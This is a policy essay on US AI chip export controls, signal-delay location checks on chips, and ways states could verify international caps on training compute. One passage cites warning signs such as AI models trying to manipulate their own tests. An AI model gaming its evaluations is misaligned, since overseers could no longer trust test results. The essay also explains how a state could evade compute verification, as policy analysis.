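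In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which extended export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners were exempt, and most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline. The administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and had damaged American diplomacy, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

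Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by allowing case-by-case review of applications that would normally have been refused. Among other conditions, it caps shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires the buyer to screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

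A Chinese or Malaysian company planning a data centre could reasonably doubt that any of these decisions would last. Malaysia had faced a cap under the diffusion rule, escaped it four months later, and needed licences again by November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

The 2022 controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Renting was not smuggling, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced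 AI Chips* (2026) points out.

The bureau reversed that position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The table combines two summaries of that rule, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), with the bureau's July rule on the Emirates.

| Where the chips are going | Does the exporter need a licence? | Who is exempt |
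|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, or companies based there | Yes, and the bureau normally refuses, though it judges some weaker chips for China case by case | Nobody in general |
| Other countries already listed for security or missile concerns | Yes, and the bureau normally agrees | Nobody in general |
| The United Arab Emirates | Yes, and the bureau normally agrees | Government agencies and approved companies |
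| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, case by case | Companies with an American headquarters or parent, if the exporter files monthly reports |
| A data centre in any country that gives companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power | Yes, case by case | Services used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports them |

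The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Running at 40% of that speed, 750 H100s would need a little over six months to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for modest projects without anyone needing a licence.

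An American-owned data centre in Malaysia is exempt from the country licence but not from the limit on Chinese customers. If the operator rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered, American law treats this as a new transfer of the chips, which needs approval.

To enforce this, the bureau relies on companies to collect information about one another. An exporter has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. The monthly reports for the five newly listed countries name the buyers, their parent companies, the chips and the quantities. The United States will learn a good deal about who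 owns computing power in Singapore or Brazil without asking either government or putting anything in the chips.

It is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to grant that power, which Congress has not passed. Unusually, the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government. The Straits Times reported that China threatened countermeasures a day after the announcement. That week, Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a partly automated news digest.

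### How a chip can show where it is

Paperwork depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in, so some American politicians want evidence from the chips themselves. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, set out a method that uses the delay of a signal:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the fresh random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
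3. The server measures the time $t$ between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the chip can be no further away than

$$d_{\max} = 150 \text{ km} \times t, \quad \text{with } t \text{ in milliseconds}.$$

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip must be within 600 km, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China, since even the southern Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. A smuggler couldn't use a relay in Malaysia to disguise a chip in Shenzhen, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. Delaying the reply would only make the chip look further away than it is.

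The method is accurate to hundreds of kilometres at best. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius of the area in which the chip might be. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it is hardly accurate enough for a data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, unless the server is nearby and the chip replies very quickly.

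A late or missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may be slow or the chip may be broken or offline. The method also fails if someone copies the key from the chip and uses it on a computer near the server. Because the method shows only where a chip is, not who is using it, it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

### The dispute over the H20

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties followed with a version in the House. The bill would give exporters six months from its becoming law to build location verification into controlled chips, and would require them to report any sign of diversion. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, also wanted chips that would not start up without a valid licence. On 23 July the White House's AI plan recommended exploring location checks.

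Eight days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20 chip, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell again. The agency cited the American calls for tracking and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door, remote off switch or spyware. Its security chief added that building one in would help hackers, who could find and use it too. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

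The American argument for location checks has four steps:

1. China's armed forces and AI companies would benefit from advanced chips that American law keeps from them.
2. Smugglers get round that law by using front companies, which paperwork and occasional inspections often miss.
3. Signal delay can show that a chip is still in a permitted country without revealing what it is computing.
4. The United States should therefore require this check, and could then safely sell more chips to countries where it now fears diversion.

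The Chinese argument starts from what the buyer can't see:

1. A chip with this function contains something that a rival government ordered and that sends messages to a server abroad.
2. Buyers can't fully inspect the chip or its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and an update could add functions later.
3. The United States has tampered with exported equipment before. Documents from the Snowden collection show the NSA intercepting network equipment in the post to install surveillance devices.
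4. If a chip can tell its maker that it is in the wrong place, the maker could also be told to switch it off. China would then be relying on computers that Washington could disable.

No law required the H20 to have a location function, and nobody has shown that it has a back door. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation was convenient. But the worry is reasonable for future chips, particularly when an American congressman has proposed a chip that needs permission to start. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers. If the report is true, the tracking was probably lawful and aimed at smugglers, but it made Nvidia's assurances less useful to Chinese buyers, because Nvidia can vouch only for its own actions.

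The third step in the American argument is the weakest. One reply from one chip reveals little, but regular replies from every chip would show roughly how many chips a country has and where it keeps them. Those facts are worth hiding for a military data centre, so this is another case of the transparency-security trade-off.

The Chip Security Act does not seem to have become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The summaries of the November rule mention no location check on the chip. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. Reuters reported that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said that customers could choose whether to install it, that the part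 running on their machines would be open source, and that the software could read information from a chip but not change anything.

Smugglers would not install software like this, so it can't catch them directly. But an honest data centre could use it to show that its chips have not moved. If a supply agreement required such reports before each new delivery, a buyer that stopped sending them would have to explain why.

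### Which designs answer which objection

Some of the Chinese objections have technical answers, though each leaves something over.

| Objection | Design feature | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware may do more than its maker admits | Open firmware, which customers can read and compile for themselves | A hidden function in the circuits |
| The delivered chip may differ from the published design | Joint inspection of chips that both sides pick at random | Inspectors may learn trade secrets, and few laboratories can examine circuits this small |
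| Washington could disable the chip | No remote shut-off, in either circuits or firmware | Washington can still stop sales, repairs and updates |
| The replies reveal where a country keeps its computers | A neutral operator that reports only whether a chip is in a permitted region | The operator has to keep the details secret |

When a chip's firmware is open, compiling the published code must produce exactly the file in the chip, a precaution Huawei neglected in Britain. Customers must also be able to refuse updates, or the maker could add a shut-off later.

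If the United States agreed to leave out the shut-off, a chip that turned up in the wrong country would keep working, and Washington could respond only by punishing the seller or withholding the next shipment. I expect many in Congress would find that too weak. But the location check is meant to find smuggled chips, and it does that just as well without a shut-off. Dropping the shut-off would also remove the most alarming Chinese objection.

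Washington could also leave the location function out of chips that it knowingly sells to China, since it already knows which country those chips are in. The function is useful mainly for chips sold to countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, whose governments can consent to it. China could still object to the export controls, but it could no longer say that chips it had lawfully bought were reporting to an American server.

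### Smuggling, copied models and the Nvidia resignation

Chips are certainly being smuggled on a large scale. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in a case that, according to American prosecutors, involved at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The total number of chips reaching China is much less certain. Governments in the region have started to respond. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

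American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation lets a developer with fewer chips catch up more cheaply, so it weakens the chip controls without violating them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. DeepSeek's researchers had written in their 2025 *Nature* paper that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though some web pages in their data contained them. Distillation normally breaks a developer's terms of service, but it is unsettled whether it breaks any law. The dispute could also hinder testing, because a foreign institute that sends a model thousands of systematic questions looks much like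 a company collecting training data.

Little is established about the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Huang had apologised to employees for being unfaithful to his wife. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspect one of the women involved, a Chinese businesswoman, of working for Beijing. National Herald's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang resigns, CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* reported that the FBI is investigating and that there are concerns she may have helped Chinese companies get Nvidia chips illegally. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* reported that before Huang left, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that Nvidia's secrets or national security had been compromised. Trump said he believed Huang was honourable.

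None of this shows that Huang passed on secrets or knew of any smuggling. But the affair matters for location checks because Nvidia makes the chips that hold the keys and, in its own software, also runs the servers that measure the delay. Chinese officials already suspected the company of serving American intelligence, and some Americans now wonder whether Chinese intelligence got close to its chief executive. Both suspicions may be wrong, but a system that needs each government to trust Nvidia's word would start at a disadvantage. It would be better for several operators to run the servers, including at least one acceptable to each side, and for each operator to publish how it measures the delay so that the others can repeat the check.

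## Verifying a limit on computing power

A supply agreement settles who gets chips. States could also agree to limit how they use the chips they already have, though so far this has only been proposed. They could commit to declaring every training run above a certain size, capping the number of operations anyone may use to train one model, or pausing large training runs for an agreed time.

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed such ideas in September 2026. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he told Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike in the Cold War, nobody could verify whether the other side was keeping its commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. Few people would dispute the lack of trust, but his claim about verification is largely a claim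 about technology, and the evidence supports only part of it.

### The case for a pact without trust

Sacks spoke shortly after people inside the leading AI companies had called for ways to slow development. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warning about the race towards self-improving AI. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed controls on the pace of development, first inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. He told CBS that a joint "speed limit" with China would be very difficult. He also wants to keep American chip restrictions on China, and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

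That same week Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that an agreement could work anyway. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, reasons as follows:

1. Neither country will hold back if it believes that the other is secretly racing ahead.
2. They won't soon agree on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither gains from losing control of an AI that copies itself, or from one that helps someone make a biological weapon.
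3. They should therefore agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear.
4. Perfect verification is impossible, but they only need to make cheating likely enough to come to light, and costly enough, that complying is the better choice.

The fourth step is consistent with the game theory of arms control, in which quick detection and a large enough penalty can replace trust. The third step is harder to carry out. Two of Wagman's warning signs are AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research and models trying to manipulate their own tests. Both happen inside companies, and OpenAI missed signs of trouble in its own agents for weeks. But she also lists unusual growth in the use of computing power, which requires buildings, electricity and chips that other states have some chance of seeing.

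Sacks also warned against handing "the whole ball game" to China. A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that pausing alone would set a country back less than he implies. In the model, the trailing country advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. This strengthens the American case for a short pause, but the United States would still need to know what China is doing.

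### What outsiders can see

Suppose that states agree on a cap of $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act. If each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, a run of that size needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days},$$

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them ban training runs above a stated size, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The table shows what a run at each size would need, using their figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s.

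| Size of the run (operations) | Chips, if it takes 100 days | Power | Chips, if it takes a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 290 | 0.3 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| $10^{25}$ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| $10^{26}$ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| $10^{27}$ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 79,000 | 79 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or water chillers that would normally serve a much larger one. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller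 one. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

By this standard, satellites would probably find the 100-day run at $10^{26}$ operations, but a cheat could spread the same work over a year and stay just below 10 MW. Electricity records would also be inconclusive, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The suspected state would also have to let foreigners see the records.

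Chip sales are a better place to look because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as H100s, they could perform more than thirty runs of $10^{26}$ operations at once. Tracking every new chip from the factory would do little to account for these older ones.

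So Sacks is wrong about the largest violations, since a state would struggle to hide 290,000 chips and the power they use. But he is right that outsiders can't tell what a data centre is doing. From the air, one training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, and telling them apart requires evidence from inside.

### How inspectors could check declared chips

Most plans for getting that evidence build on one by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. It has three parts:

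1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for it.
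3. Governments keep a register of chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors can choose chips at random and notice if any are missing.

The developer keeps its data and its model, and a refusal to cooperate counts as evidence of cheating, as it would in a financial audit. Shavit offered this as a set of problems to solve, not a finished system. For example, the chips used for AI training also run climate models, and he found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish the two.

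Two large surveys developed the idea. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in California that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. They found that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divided verification into four checks, and anyone trying to cheat will target the weakest one. The checks are that declared work took place as described, that the resulting models have the required properties, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centres are hidden.

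The table summarises the main methods.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | How much computing power a country has, and where | Companies keep sales records, but an international register is only a proposal |
| Declared workloads | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors a claim to test | Roughly what each operator uses its chips for | Cloud companies already record much of this for billing |
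| Random inspection | That large-scale cheating is unlikely | Serial numbers, logs and whatever inspectors see on the way | Established in arms control, a proposal for AI chips |
| Partial re-running | That the developer trained the model as stated | The model and its data, unless a secure facility does the work | Research prototypes |
| Power and activity sensors | Whether a chip was busy, and roughly what with | When and how heavily an operator uses its chips | Laboratory prototypes |
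| Attestation | What software a chip ran | Little besides hashes | On sale for commercial security, but too weak against a state |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a model, or a calculation, has a stated property | Almost nothing else | Prototypes, mostly for small models |
| Joint or neutral data centre | That only agreed work took place there | Possibly a great deal to whoever runs it | A proposal |

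### Why a few random checks can be enough

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip or check every record. If a share $q$ of the records is false, the chance that $k$ random checks find at least one false record is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the operator has ten thousand records or ten billion. The same calculation applies to chips. If 29,000 of a country's million chips took part in a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

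Shavit estimated how much work this would take worldwide. He assumed 10 million chips as fast as H100s, each storing a hash about once every ten days, and wanted a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month. Catching a run of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take about 6,000 chip inspections a year. Catching a run of $10^{25}$ would take 77,000, because it leaves hashes on far fewer chips. He thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about six inspectors would be enough to catch the larger run. But his guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, since a run that has barely exceeded it may not have left any incriminating hashes.

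Sampling also assumes that every chip is on the register and that inspectors will recognise a false record when they examine it. They would check each selected chip's serial number and logs, and look for signs of tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests checking records of large training runs and keeping inspectors permanently at some sites. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends both routine visits and challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. A state that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could instead send the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds secrets.

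Inspectors also need to account for chip time outside declared training runs. An operator with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 8% of them. To rule out such a run, the operator's records have to account for more than 92% of its chips' time. An operator with a million chips has to account for more than 99%. The largest companies, which are the most able to break the cap, therefore need the most complete records.

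### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test whether a training record is true by repeating part of the training. The developer regularly saves the model and lists the data used between one saved version and the next. It gives the inspectors hashes of the saved versions and data lists at the time, so that it can't change them later without being detected. The inspectors then pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved version on the listed data, and check whether they get the next version.

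Repeating 1% of a run of $10^{26}$ operations is feasible, since it would take about 29,000 chip-days, or 290 chips for 100 days. The results won't match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method that compares the changes made to the model during training and uses experiments to decide how much difference is normal. The tolerance must be wide enough for honest developers to pass but narrow enough to catch cheats. Spotting data and code designed to pass such a test is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

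Another problem is where to run the check. The developer won't hand its model to a rival government, and the rival won't trust a check run on the developer's own computers. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

Inspectors could rely less on re-running if they could recognise training from its physical traces. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that a chip already produces, such as power and memory use. One classifier detects whether the chip is doing AI work, and a second detects whether that work is training, without using absolute levels of power and memory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the electric current going into an Nvidia H200, using external sensors that don't depend on the chip's own reports.

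*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but these are early results from cooperative settings where nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. If 5% of honest jobs set off an alarm, an operator running 10,000 honest jobs would face 500 false accusations. Sensors are more useful for choosing which records to re-run than for deciding who has cheated.

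### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

With attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has run. Nvidia already sells chips with this kind of security feature, which companies use to protect their data. A government could also use attestation to confirm that the model a developer released is the one that passed a safety test.

A state that owns a chip can take as long as it likes to break into it, and could then sign false statements. Shavit expects such attacks to succeed but to leave physical damage that an inspector would notice, so he wants inspections as well as attestation. China's fear of back doors in American chips is a different problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique could assure both sides that a chip is free of hidden functions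 if either side is a highly capable attacker.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of these proofs for AI. One proves that a particular model produced a particular answer, another that each step of a training run used the declared data, and a third that the training or the finished model has an overall property.

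The second kind is closest to what a cap requires, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that it would take too much computation to be practical for a full training run of a large language model. Their prototype instead proves how well a finished model performs on texts chosen by the auditor. In benchmarks of its main operations, proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second.

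This proof shows how good the model is, not how many operations went into it, so it would suit a limit on what models can do better than a limit on computing power. Even a complete proof about a declared run can't show that the developer didn't do another one elsewhere, so inspectors still need to know about every chip.

### Data centres that rivals could share

Two rivals could jointly own a small data centre, or ask a neutral country to run one, and use it only to re-run selected work. This would be much easier than moving all their training there. But whoever controls the building could steal the models that pass through it, so each side would want its own guards and a say over every piece of equipment.

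Some designs aim to require less trust. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed "digital perimeters" to record the traffic of a whole group of computers. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to do this, which would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that goes in or out and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who can later ask to have some of the original data checked in a secure facility. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together, so that neither can use them to hide a message.

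By one estimate, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device should make it very hard to get a forbidden model out of the data centre, though it would not stop someone from training one there. It depends on guards to block other ways out, such as a hidden radio link or a disk in someone's pocket.

Simpler methods could work sooner if states accepted more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and restricting the connections between groups. The connections would still be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the data exchanges that large-scale training normally requires. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and would require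 owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't be confident about what they are doing. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stay off.

A complete shutdown of known chips would be easier to verify than a moderate cap, because an inspector would only have to confirm that nothing is running. It would also be far more expensive, since the same chips serve paying customers. More precise verification methods are valuable mainly because they would let useful work continue.

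### What a cap would miss

Hidden chips are the most obvious gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. The best protection may be the builders, electricians and engineers such a site needs, since any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, though these would work less well if few people knew the secret or those who did were loyal.

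A developer could also split a training run across several sites. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each could together perform $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days, and each would draw only about 3 MW. Training this way is harder because the sites have to keep exchanging data, but researchers are getting better at it. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

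A limit on training also doesn't restrict how people use a model afterwards. A company can run more copies of it, or let it work longer on each problem, without starting a new training run. Once a forbidden model exists, anyone who has the file can copy it and may be able to run it on much less hardware than it took to train. An agreement could also count the computing power used to run models, but it would then cover most ordinary AI business.

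Better training methods weaken a fixed cap even if everyone obeys it. If algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, then after two years a training run of $10^{26}$ operations could achieve what once took $9 \times 10^{26}$. To keep the same models out of reach, states would have to lower a cap of $10^{26}$ operations to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. A run of that size needs only about 3,200 chips for 100 days, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. A pause might slow this progress, since researchers learn partly from large experiments, but they could still improve their methods on small ones.

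### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Most of these plans borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. States declare their material, and inspectors count it, take samples and seal containers so that tampering shows. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the same standard, so that a state couldn't break into a chip without leaving marks. The number of inspectors needed is also manageable. Shavit estimated that 232 could watch for runs of $10^{25}$ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

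The IAEA's history also shows the risk of undeclared sites. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq worked on a bomb in other buildings, some at the same complex.

In several ways chips are harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium years later, but a chip keeps no trace of an old calculation unless something recorded it at the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors could tell permitted Soviet missiles from banned ones by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no comparable instrument for detecting a dangerous model. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and this figure doesn't shrink every year, whereas the computing power needed for a given model does.

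The trade-off between transparency and security is also worse than it was for nuclear power, because inspecting a country's data centres may reveal company secrets, government work and military plans. A stolen model, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied to many places overnight.

The political arrangement would differ too. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites of their choosing. A limit on AI would have to bind the United States and China first, so it would be more like the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side inspected the other. Sacks spoke only of checking on China. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media had demanded that the United States first show that safety rules were equally effective for its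 own companies. Americans who want inspectors in Chinese data centres will have to accept Chinese or neutral inspectors in American ones.

### The time left to respond

Even reliable detection of a violation is useful only if the other side can still respond. In Gan's model, this gets harder during a pause. As computing power grows, a country that secretly resumes training needs less time to reach the point where everyone stopped, so its rival has less time to act. In one example, both countries have enough reason to keep to a pause for 18.9 months. Matching safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring could make a pause last much longer.

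The more advanced tools would take longer than that. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread enough. If the United States and China signed a pause now, they would have to rely on inspectors, cables and switched-off chips for most of it. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with small trials, which AI safety institutes could help to run, and inviting experts to try to cheat. The two governments could hold a trial at one ordinary data centre in each country before either had decided on a limit, and it would begin to show whether Sacks is right.

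## Are states turning to national and regional rules?

Governments have passed many AI laws since 2024. A government can pass a national law on its own, whereas verifying a limit on computing power would need the consent of at least two governments that distrust each other. States never had a common system for AI that these laws could break up, although commentators often call the trend fragmentation. The useful question is whether states are leaving, or refusing to join, arrangements they could share.

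### Four things that states can separate

States can separate their rules, tests, infrastructure or meeting forums. The table shows what evidence would count for and against each kind of separation.

| | Evidence of separation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The same model faces different legal duties in different places | Laws that copy each other's duties, or accept compliance with a foreign law |
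| Tests | Each government tests by its own methods and ignores foreign results | Common methods, exchanged results, access for foreign testers |
| Infrastructure | Each bloc runs AI on chips, data centres and models that no other bloc can switch off | Continued dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Forums | Rival groups of states settle AI questions in different organisations | States that belong to several organisations at once |

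States can separate in one way without separating in others. The European Union and the United States have their own medicine laws and approval agencies, but since 2019 each has accepted the other's inspections of most factories that make human medicines. They also have separate navigation satellites, Galileo and GPS, but agreed in 2004 to make the signals compatible, so a phone can use both.

Separate rules are also weak evidence of distrust. Governments have regulated cars and food differently even when relations between them were good, because their voters and industries wanted different things. Knowing when a government started on a measure and what it was reacting to helps show whether distrust played a part.

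### The summits, the UN and Shanghai

Several overlapping institutions govern AI, and none is in charge of the rest. Kal Raustiala and David Victor, writing about plant genetic resources in 2004, called this kind of arrangement a regime complex. For AI, it includes the OECD, whose 2019 principles the first Trump administration endorsed, and the Council of Europe, whose AI treaty the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024. It also includes the standards bodies, the Network of testing institutes, a series of summits and two new UN bodies.

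A government that expects to lose in one institution can take the subject to another, which scholars call forum-shifting. In the classic case, the United States wanted stricter patent protection in the 1980s than developing countries would accept in the UN's intellectual property agency. It moved the issue into world trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return, and got a binding agreement in 1994. Developing countries later raised their objections in health and biodiversity bodies. Overlapping institutions can therefore produce strong rules, but they favour states that have the means to choose where to negotiate.

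The AI summits are the most visible part of the complex. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned in his speech against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and had too little on national security.

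A year later, in Delhi, all three countries endorsed a declaration, along with most of the other governments that attended. The declaration is weaker evidence of renewed cooperation than it seems, because it was voluntary and committed nobody to tests or limits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

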